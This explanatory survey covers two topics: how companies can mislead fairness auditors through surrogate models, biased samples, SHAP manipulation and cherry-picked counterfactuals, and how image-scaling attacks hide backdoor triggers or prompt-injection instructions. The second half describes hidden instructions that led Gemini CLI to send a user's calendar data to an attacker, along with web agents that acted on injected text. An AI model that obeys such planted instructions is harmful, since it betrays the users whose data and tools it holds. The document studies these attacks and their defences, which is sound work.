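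## Explanations and samples chosen by the audited company

A company can often mislead auditors without falsifying its model's output, unlike a company that shuffles scores or answers auditors with a different rule from the one it applies to customers. Many short rule lists imitate the same model about equally well, a dataset contains a vast number of possible samples, and a rejected applicant could usually have succeeded in several different ways. The company can choose the rule list, sample or explanation that makes it look best.

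### A surrogate that looks fairer than the model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a group of people who demand to know how a company decided about them. The company labels their records with its model's decisions and searches for a rule list, a series of if-then rules that apply in order. The search minimizes

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{misc} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

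where misc is the share of people on whom the list and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. For each setting of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the algorithm (LaundryML) produces 50 lists, and the company chooses among them.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on random forests. On Adult, a set of US census records with incomes, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13. The best rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rule list, but the list agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, which would make it hard to defend as an explanation.

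Answering a single complaint is easier because the list only has to reproduce one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues examined the 2,634 rejected women in Adult whose closest neighbours in the data showed a gap above 0.05. With $\beta = 0.9$, they found a list for each woman that gave the same decision and had no gap among those neighbours.

A follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, covered four datasets and four fairness measures. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the model agreed with it on more than 92% of people in Adult, 96% in a bank marketing dataset, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in a dataset of credit card defaults. The credit card result is weak evidence because the original models had gaps of at most 0.04. The surrogates agreed about as well with the model's decisions on new people and with the decisions of other models,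 so a company could keep using its explanation after updating its model.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still hide a large difference in approval rates between two groups. If the groups are equally large and the surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of people, it can hide a gap of 20 percentage points, because the other 10% can all belong to one group and make up 20% of it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, mention a proposal to compare fidelity separately for each group. A company could get round this check with a surrogate that raises one group's approval rate by ten points and lowers the other's by ten, which hides the same gap while keeping fidelity at 90% in both groups.

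But an auditor who can measure fidelity already has the model's decisions. If the auditor also knows each person's group, they can compute the model's own gap between groups and ignore the surrogate. This kind of fairwashing mainly threatens people who see only the surrogate, such as customers.

### Choosing the people in the sample

Suppose a bank has approved 60% of 500 loan applicants from group A and 30% of 500 from group B. The ratio of the rates is 0.5, so the bank fails the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment law under which the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The bank then gives an auditor 100 records from each group, with 60 approvals in A and 50 in B. The ratio in this sample is 0.83, so the bank passes, although every record is genuine.

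An auditor who knows B's true rate expects about 30 approvals in a random sample of 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$. The 50 approvals in this sample are more than four standard deviations above that. But if the auditor doesn't know the true rate, the sample looks like a random one from a bank that approves half of B.

The sample might still look unrepresentative in other ways. If income decides who gets a loan and the bank draws its 50 successful B applicants at random from all 150, the sampled B applicants will be noticeably richer than B as a whole. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how to avoid this. Its algorithm fixes the number of approvals in each group and chooses records that keep the sample as close as possible to the full dataset. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance,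 the least total movement of records needed to turn one distribution into the other. The bank would favour successful applicants just above the income limit and leave out rejected ones just below it.

In a simulation with 1,000 applicants and a true gap of 0.2, Fukuchi and colleagues published 200 records with a gap below 0.1. The detector had 200 independent records for comparison and knew that income was the only other feature that mattered. When the published approval rate was 60% in both groups, statistical tests rejected the sample about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honestly drawn sample. Experiments with the COMPAS and Adult datasets gave similar results.

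They conclude that any realistic detector would fail too, but their theorem covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. Their simulated detector also had no decisions in its comparison data, so it could not check approval rates.

The 60% in the simulation is midway between the groups' true rates of 50% and 70%. The bank could similarly submit 50 approvals from A and 40 from B. Their ratio would be exactly 0.8, and each figure would be only a little over two standard deviations from what an auditor who knows both rates would expect.

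### Choosing whom to compare with

An auditor can close this gap by asking for the model's output on everyone. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, start from there. The auditor has all the scores and sees that one group does worse. The company replies that the model doesn't use sex and that other, legitimate features explain the difference. To check this, the auditor computes SHAP values for pairs of people, one from each group, and averages them:

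$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{group 0},\; z \sim \text{group 1}}\big[\phi_i(f, x, z)\big], \qquad \sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]$$

The averages add up to the gap between the groups, so $\Phi_{\text{sex}}$ is the part of the gap that SHAP attributes to sex. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a subset of each group's full records, and it chooses the subset itself.

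Suppose a model gives part-time working women a score of 0.4 and everyone else 0.8. If the auditor compares a part-time woman with a part-time man, only sex differs, so sex gets the whole difference of −0.4. If the auditor compares her with a full-time man, sex and working hours get −0.2 each. The average for sex would be −0.3 with equal numbers of part-time and full-time men, but it is −0.2 if the company submits only full-time men. All men score 0.8, so the scores in the sample match those in the full list.

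Laberge and colleagues automate this choice. They leave the sample of the disadvantaged group random and give each person $z_j$ in the other group a weight $\omega_j$, in essence by solving

$$\min_{\omega}\; \Big|\sum_j \omega_j\, \Phi_{\text{sex}}(z_j)\Big| + \lambda\, W(\text{original scores},\, \text{weighted scores})$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The company draws its sample with these weights, runs the auditor's likely tests on it and adjusts $\lambda$ until the tests rarely raise an alarm. Across real datasets, the attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by up to 90%. In one example from Adult, gender went from the most negative attribution to sixth place.

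The trick depends on interactions between features. If being a woman lowered the score by a fixed amount whatever her working hours, the attribution for sex would be the same whichever man she was compared with. An auditor who holds the full list of scores can counter the trick by picking entries at random and asking for those people's records. The company would then have to forge records rather than select them.

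Partial dependence plots have a similar weakness. They show how a model's average output changes when one feature takes the same value $v$ in every row of a dataset:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_i^{\text{other}})$$

A model might score everyone 0.8 except people over 60 with low incomes, who get 0.2. If half the people in the data have low incomes, the plot falls from 0.8 to 0.5 at age 60. If the company cuts that share to 10%, the plot falls only to 0.74. Laberge and colleagues cite work by Baniecki and others that manipulates explanations this way, by poisoning the data without changing the model.

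### Legal duties to explain

European law gives people a right to some explanations but lets companies largely choose their form. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

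The word "actually" seems to count against a surrogate that the company never used to make decisions. However, the Court also indicated that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August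 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from most of those duties but applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a loan applicant can already rely on it.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but the bank does not tell her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

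They call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available one by the company's own criterion. Their worked case is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the five changes that would reverse her rejection:

| Change | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

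If the bank has promised the explanation with the fewest changes, it must give the one that mentions sex. But if it looks at the candidates before naming its criterion, it can give the other explanation and say that it minimizes distance, which is an equally defensible criterion.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice a company manipulating its choice of explanations. They trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a common program for doing so. The company claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and random seeds found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In eight of the first 100, the company had passed over a better explanation. At that rate, an auditor checking ten random cases would miss the manipulation about 43%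 of the time, and one checking 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time.

The auditor's task is much harder without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with many seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and compared averages over 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs, the runs with the ban changed fewer features. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so chance can outweigh the effect of the ban. An auditor who sees only the explanations can prove cherry-picking by finding one better counterfactual, but can hardly ever rule it out.

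A company can also build favouritism into the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals look equally demanding for two groups. Adding a small, specific perturbation to the input leads the counterfactual search to much easier changes for members of one group. An auditor who tests only ordinary inputs would miss this difference.

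Hinns and colleagues recommend using standard, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect manipulation afterwards. This is useful only if the company commits to a procedure before it sees the results, and the commitment covers the seeds and the tie-breaking rule as well as the criterion.

### What statistical tests can detect

Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, measured how far a company can improve its ratio without failing a test. In their setup, the company submits 10% or 20% of its dataset, and a supervisory authority with the full data compares the two distributions using seven tests, each at the 95% level. The company knows the tests and tries many samples. The table shows the highest ratio any of the paper's eight methods achieved while passing all seven tests.

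| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company reached the legal threshold of 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, two of which started close to it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so the ratio in a sample of 2,000 depends on roughly 20 people. Methods that created new records were easy to detect, while methods that reweighted or swapped real ones did best.

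Larger samples helped the authority throughout. In the bank example, a sample of 200 per group with 100 and 80 approvals would put B's figure about 3.1 standard deviations from the true value instead of 2.2. Adding tests also helps, but it causes more false alarms. If the seven tests were independent, an honest company would fail at least one 30% of the time. An authority that holds the full dataset can compute the true ratio itself, so it needs the tests mainly to show that the company submitted a misleading sample.

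### Manipulation after the audit

If the auditor chooses the records, the company can still change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much harm this allows when the new model must repeat the old answers only on the audited records. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could flip to widen the gap, $B$ the number of records the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Then even the best choice of records leaves room for an increase of at least

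$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

In the bank example, the company could reject the 150 successful applicants in B and accept the 200 unsuccessful ones in A, so $N = 350$. If the auditor checks 200 of these 350 people, the gap can still grow by $150/500 = 0.3$, from 0.3 to 0.6. If the auditor instead chooses 200 records at random from all 1,000, only about 70 of the 350 would be checked, and the gap could grow by about 0.56. The company would only need a stored list of the audited answers to do this.

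Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor whose sample must accurately estimate the original gap. This usually gives the company more room to flip decisions, because the auditor can no longer concentrate on the ones most worth flipping. They cite an earlier proof that, against sufficiently flexible models, no black-box strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling.

These are worst cases, because the theorem assumes a company that wants to discriminate as much as possible. A real bank wants to make money and would lose some by rejecting good customers. In Verma's experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases also stayed below the theoretical bound. Still, the calculation shows that an auditor can learn little about later decisions from a single audit. The auditor can remove much of the company's freedom by returning unannounced and checking decisions that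 customers have already received.

### Knowledge the company doesn't have

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the auditor sees neither the model nor its training data, and the provider passes if the gap between groups on the audit set is at most some $\varepsilon$. A provider that recognizes the audit set can pass by behaving fairly only on that set, so the auditor needs something to check the answers against.

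*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes auditing with a set of cases for which the auditor knows the correct answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair may make them less accurate, and the auditor can then notice the errors. The paper derives limits on how much unfairness a company can conceal, provided the auditor keeps this knowledge secret.

The bank example shows why the auditor's knowledge should stay secret. An auditor who knows that B's approval rate is 30% would catch a sample with 50 approvals from B. But if the bank learns what the auditor knows, it can submit 30 approvals from B and only 36 from A. The sample then matches B's true approval rate, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is again 0.83.

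A second source of data would have a similar effect. Decision letters from 40 randomly chosen B customers should include about 12 approvals if the true rate is 30%, and about 20 if it is 50%. The sample must be random because rejected customers may be more willing to share their letters.

### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

Sometimes the company won't reveal the model, and the customer doesn't trust the company's explanation. *ExpProof* (2025) addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the secret data behind it. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights and another to a random number. A commitment hides its content but prevents the company from changing it later. LIME's settings, such as the sampling method and the width of the noise, are public.

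When a customer submits an input, the company computes the decision, uses a cryptographic hash function to generate LIME's perturbed copies of the input, and fits the explanation to the model's answers. It also computes a second set of numbers that shows how close the fit is to the best possible fit. The customer receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model and the published procedure.

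This prevents a company from inventing an explanation, using a different model for it, or rerunning LIME with new random numbers until the result looks good. But the proof covers only the calculation. A model that detects LIME's artificial copies and treats them differently would still get a valid proof, because LIME would have run correctly on a deceptive model. The company could also try many settings in private before choosing the public ones, unless a regulator prescribes them.

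### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reject post-hoc explanations where the company and the person receiving the explanation have opposed interests. They argue that no uniquely correct explanation exists, even within the limited data the algorithm works with. A company can therefore offer an accurate model and explanations that nobody can successfully contest, without trying to fool any particular method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes the stronger claim that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying fair reasoning. It bases this partly on the theorem by Anders and colleagues, which it extends to all axiomatic methods, although their proof covers only certain gradient-based explanations.

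The results on surrogates and counterfactuals support Bordt and colleagues' argument in cases where the company chooses the explanation. In Hinns's example, both counterfactuals are true and both criteria are reasonable, so the customer has nothing to refute. Requiring the company to commit to a method in advance would stop it from trying several and picking the one it prefers, but the agreed method would still be one of several defensible ones.

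Better-designed audits help with questions that have a definite answer. An auditor who draws records at random and compares them with real decisions can establish whether the bank approves 30% or 50% of B, without any explanation of the model. An auditor with access to the model can also submit the same part-time worker once as a woman and once as a man, and see the score change from 0.4 to 0.8. The company can defeat this by recognizing test inputs, but that means actively deceiving the auditor, which is riskier than choosing a convenient chart.

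The question is harder in Laberge's scenario, where everyone agrees that the groups fare differently but disagrees about why. If the bank's model uses working hours, and far more women than men work part-time, swapping the sex on an application may change nothing. SHAP can attribute the whole difference to working hours, and that may describe the model accurately. But no explanation method can settle the legal question of whether working hours are an acceptable ground for refusing a loan.

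## Images that change when they are scaled down

In the bank, the clerk looks at the uploaded photograph, while the network scores a copy shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. An image-scaling attack makes these two images show different things. The bank keeps a photograph of a forged card with the name the customer wants, but the network scores a picture of somebody's genuine card. A heat map is little help because it marks features of the small picture, which the clerk never sees.

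### How software picks the pixels

To shrink a picture, software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write this for a single row of pixels $s$ as

$$d_p = \sum_u w(p\beta - u)\, s_u$$

Here $d_p$ is pixel $p$ of the new image, and $\beta$ is the scaling ratio, the number of old pixels per new one. The kernel $w$ weights each old pixel according to its distance from the sampling point $p\beta$. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives the closest pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Bilinear scaling uses a triangular kernel, so weights fall off with distance, and bicubic scaling uses a wider, curved kernel. Area scaling averages all the pixels in the window equally.

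Suppose that nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks a picture from 1024 × 1024 to 256 × 256. The software copies one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, or 65,536 of the original 1,048,576. Only these 6.25% affect the result, so the other fifteen pixels in each block could have any value. If the bank's server used this method, 50,176 of the photograph's 12 million pixels, about 0.4%, would determine what the network receives.

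Suppose all 16 pixels in a light grey block have the value 200, and an attacker gives the value 20 to the one pixel that the software will copy. The small picture gets a nearly black pixel at this position, but the average brightness of the original block falls only to 188.75. Someone looking at the full-size picture sees a slightly darker grey or a little noise.

Image-scaling attacks deliberately cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern because a system samples it too sparsely. Aliasing can also make a striped shirt shimmer on television.

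### The smallest change that works

The attacker has a source image $S$, which people should see, and a smaller target image $T$, which the model should receive. The attack looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other during scaling:

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

No pixel of the scaled picture may differ from the target by more than $\epsilon$, and all values must stay between 0 and 255. Common libraries scale first horizontally and then vertically, which is equivalent to multiplying the image by two fixed matrices, $L \cdot (S+\Delta) \cdot R$. The problem therefore splits into separate problems for rows and columns, which standard quadratic-programming software can solve. None of these involve the neural network, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size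 of the scaled picture. Even a network that resisted every ordinary adversarial example would misjudge the card, because the picture it receives shows a genuine one.

The weights determine how visible the change has to be. Suppose the attacker wants to shift one new pixel by $t$. If neighbouring windows don't overlap, the cheapest way is to move each old pixel in proportion to its weight, and the squared size of the change is

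$$\frac{t^2}{\sum_u w_u^2}$$

With nearest-neighbour scaling, a single source pixel has a weight of 1, so changing an output pixel by $t$ requires a squared change of $t^2$ in the source. If sixteen pixels count equally, each has a weight of 1/16, and the smallest possible sum of squared changes is $16t^2$. Every pixel in the block then has to change by the full $t$, so the attacker has to overwrite the source with the target.

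Quiring and colleagues measure the damage to the source image as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel. They treat more than 25 decibels as a strong match with the original and less than 15 as a failure to hide the attack. If every pixel in the scaled-down image has to shift by 100 levels at a scaling ratio of 4, the formula gives 20 decibels for nearest-neighbour scaling and 8 for area scaling. At a ratio of 8, nearest-neighbour scaling rises to 26 decibels and area scaling stays at 8. A larger source image therefore helps the attacker only when the scaling kernel leaves out most of its pixels.

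### One name, different kernels

The root cause, according to Quiring and colleagues, is the relation between the width of the kernel, $\sigma$, and the scaling ratio. The share of the original pixels that the software considers is at most

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\, \sigma_v}{\beta_h\, \beta_v}$$

where the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The attacker usually controls $\beta$ by choosing the size of the file. The programmer of the library controls $\sigma$, and programmers have made different choices. These are the widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of three libraries:

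| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | $2\beta$ |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | $4\beta$ |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | $6\beta$ |
| Area | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |

At a scaling ratio of 8, OpenCV's bilinear scaling uses at most 4 of every 64 pixels, or 6.25%, the same share as nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4. Pillow widens the kernel in proportion to the ratio, so its bilinear window is 16 pixels wide and each original pixel contributes to several pixels in the scaled image. An attacker who changes an original pixel to control one scaled pixel therefore also alters neighbouring scaled pixels, and has to make further changes to compensate.

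So a library's documentation can describe its scaling as "bilinear" without specifying whether it is safe. When the scaling ratio is an odd whole number, OpenCV's sampling point falls exactly on one pixel and the neighbours' weights drop to zero, so bilinear scaling behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling. At a ratio of 5, it uses only 4% of the picture's pixels. Defaults also differed between PyTorch and Pillow, the library it relies on. PyTorch used the stretched bilinear kernel, while Pillow 6.0 used nearest-neighbour scaling when called directly.

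Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs with scaling ratios between 2 and 10, using the classifier VGG19. The attack produced the target class close to 100% of the time with every algorithm they tried except Pillow's bilinear scaling, where it succeeded 87% of the time, and area scaling, which needs a different attack. They also showed manipulated pictures to 36 participants and asked what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed the hidden picture in most cases at ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted it.

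### Hiding poisoned training images

Xiao and colleagues introduced the attack in 2019 and showed that an outsider can work out a system's scaling algorithm and target size by sending it specially made images. Quiring and Rieck applied the attack to training data in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). Most poisoning attacks leave visible traces, such as a small square pasted onto many pictures, which a person browsing the dataset may notice. If the square appears only after scaling, browsing the originals doesn't reveal it.

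The experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels and a network that takes 32 by 32 inputs, a scaling ratio of 8. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. With the trigger in 5% of the training pictures, the network assigned almost every test picture containing the trigger to the attacker's class, and hiding the square did not make the backdoor less effective. Close inspection showed unusual noise in the corner of a manipulated picture, so a careful reviewer is more likely to notice the manipulation than a quick one.

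A second version leaves the labels correct. To make a network classify one particular dog as a cat, the attacker blends a faint copy of that dog into many cat pictures, and the network learns to associate it with cats. The faint dog is normally barely visible, but with the scaling attack it appears only in the scaled-down copies used for training.

In August 2020, Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind, according to TU Braunschweig (2020), his university at the time.

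### Written instructions for AI assistants

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can read text in an image. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a language model processes, in the hope that the model will follow them as if the user had given them. A visible instruction in a picture might make the user suspicious. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described pictures in which the instruction appears only after scaling. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, made the attack work on these products:

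- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface and its programming interface
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI with Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture. Scaling it down revealed an instruction, which the model followed by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI did not ask for permission, because Zapier's default configuration approved all tool calls automatically. It also showed no preview of the picture. Vertex AI Studio did show the picture, but at full size, so a user who checked it would not see the instruction.

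According to AllMind AI, a service that analyses news for investors, Google acknowledged the research but regards it as a risk that arises when users switch off safeguards, not a vulnerability in the default configuration. That is compatible with the demonstration, because Gemini CLI's own defaults may be safe even though a user who accepts Zapier's defaults loses the confirmation step without deliberately choosing to. But Google's reply addresses the data theft, not the mismatch between what the user sees and what the model reads, which was also present in the other products, whatever their permissions.

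Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack can work on these products but not how reliably. The firm had to identify each product's scaling algorithm and implementation before choosing an image to match. It also notes that prompt injections without scaling had already succeeded against other coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Scaling hides the instruction from the user, and the harm depends on what the agent can do after reading it. A follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the search to other preprocessing steps, including dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

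### Chameleon and its 91%

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusts a picture in response to the model's answers, whereas Trail of Bits computed its pictures in advance. It adds faint noise, sends the picture to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the result and changes the noise, for up to 50 rounds. The score rises if the attack succeeds and falls with visible change and low confidence in the answer. The attack succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with a search that keeps only improvements, and in 91 of 100 with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates several candidates.

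These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The trials used only 20 images and one model. Zeeshan and Satti count a success when the model follows the injected prompt or the attacker achieves some other goal. Their measure of manipulated decisions includes any unintended classification or response, yet it has the same values, 87% and 91%. They report no success rate for unmodified images, though a model's answers vary between queries and the search stops at the first success. If 4% of queries produced an unintended answer by chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed in 87% of trials without any optimization.

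Zeeshan and Satti also don't report what happens when the model receives the manipulated picture at full resolution. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the effect depends on scaling at all. One result suggests that it may not: success stayed between 86% and 92% with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and Zeeshan and Satti report that the attack transfers almost completely between them. An attack that depends on a few sampled pixels should work less well when the sampling changes.

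The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks without feedback, but neither figure appears in the results. Each round includes a query, yet the search reportedly averaged 23.4 rounds and only 12.5 queries per trial, and the genetic algorithm 31.7 rounds and 15.8 queries. The claim that the changes are imperceptible is doubtful too. The average distances correspond to about 21 and 23 decibels, below the 25 that Quiring and colleagues consider a strong match, and the largest distance corresponds to 13. Chameleon is a plausible idea for an attack, but the experiment doesn't establish how well it works.

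### Letters that emerge from texture

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the model fails to recover the hidden instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but recovers it after scaling. Chameleon does not include this comparison.

Another difference is that their pictures spread the instruction over the whole image instead of placing it in a few sampled pixels. An image generator produces a detailed scene, such as dense leaves or woven cloth, in which the lighter and darker areas loosely follow the shapes of letters. At full size, a viewer mostly sees the leaves or cloth. As the picture shrinks, the fine detail averages out and the letters remain, much as a large mosaic becomes readable from a distance.

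Zhao and colleagues combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 test pictures. They finalized the pictures before sending any to the four target models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash), and used feedback only from Qwen2.5-VL during development. Each target model was asked to describe the picture and report any text in it, and another model compared the answer with the hidden instruction. At 64 by 64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average, compared with 41.08% for an existing generator that embeds patterns in pictures. Because the question asked explicitly about text, the result shows that the models could read the instruction but doesn't show whether they would obey it.

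Success fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128, 6.85% at 224 by 224 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. These particular files would therefore rarely work against a system that gives its model a picture of at least 224 pixels a side. The test doesn't rule out more effective files, however. Zhao and colleagues selected the pictures for scaling from 512 to 64, a ratio of 8, and going from 512 to 224 is a ratio of only 2.3. They did not try larger originals with correspondingly larger letters.

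They then put the pictures on web pages and had two agents, programs that operate a browser for a user, work on those pages. The percentages in the table are out of the 300 cases.

| Agent | Noticed the instruction, baseline | Noticed it, attack | Acted harmfully, baseline | Acted harmfully, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 37.33 | 67.67 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o | 12.67 | 30.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 |

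The agents detected the hidden text far more often but rarely acted on it. Harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 cases for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. These increases could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the images can influence an agent but do not reliably take control of it.

### What the defences do and cost

A defence against altered sampling pixels may do nothing against letters hidden in texture, so the two attacks are worth comparing separately. The following figures come from the 2020 experiments by Quiring and colleagues, from *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), and from the defence tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used a separate set of pictures and a different model for those tests.

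| Defence | Altered sampling pixels | Letters in texture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area averaging | Hidden picture becomes visible at full size | Attack success 67%, against 68% without defence | Slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, some blur |
| Kernel that widens with the ratio | Hidden picture becomes visible | Probably no protection | Slower, since it reads every pixel |
| Median repair | Original class restored in 99.6–100% of attacks | 67%, against 68%, with a simpler median filter | Time grows with the size of the original |
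| Detection | Finds 99–100% of attacks on the whole picture | 24.3%, against 61.4% without defence | Someone must deal with rejected pictures |

Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight, so an attacker can't control the result by changing only a few of them. Quiring and colleagues tested it with two attacks designed to defeat it. One spread small changes over each block, and the other turned individual pixels black or white until the block had the right average. Both always produced the target class, but they overwrote so much of the source image that the target became visible. Choosing a source that already resembled the target helped only a little. With Pillow's wider kernels, an attack that tried to limit the number of heavily changed pixels succeeded in one of 240 cases, and that image showed obvious traces.

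These algorithms reduce the influence of the manipulated pixels but don't remove them. The network no longer classifies the result as the target, but the remaining noise sometimes makes it misclassify the source. Averaging can also blur detail needed for classification.

Averaging does not stop an attack that hides letters in texture, because averaging is what makes the letters visible. Zhao and colleagues built their attack around Lanczos scaling, which, by the widths listed above, already covers every pixel at a ratio of 8. This supports Trail of Bits' advice not to rely on finding the least vulnerable algorithm. But replacing a fixed narrow kernel is an easy way to stop the original attack, and the advice goes too far if it discourages that.

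**Repairing the sampled pixels.** The defender knows which pixels the scaler will read, so software can replace only those pixels before scaling. Quiring and colleagues replace each one with the median of the pixels around it, leaving out any others that the scaler will read. At a scaling ratio of 4, the surrounding pixels come from an 8-by-8 window. An attacker who knows about the filter has to change roughly half of the window to control its median. In their tests, the filter stopped attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels, and changing 20% already left clear traces in the picture.

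The median filter kept the network's original answer on about 99% of unmodified pictures. A faster variant, which copies a random pixel from the window, kept it on 89% to 98%. Both took far longer than nearest-neighbour scaling, but only a little over a tenth of the time needed to run VGG19 on the picture, so the delay matters mainly for small networks or real-time systems. *Adversarial Preprocessing* describes the median filter as protection against all variants of the attack, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) found most scaling defences ineffective against black-box attacks that combine weaknesses of the scaler and the model.

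**Detection.** Repairing a picture removes an attack without revealing it, but a company may want to know that somebody has tampered with its training data. Early detectors shrank a picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. They missed the backdoors that Quiring and Rieck had hidden, because the trigger was a small square that hardly changed the picture as a whole.

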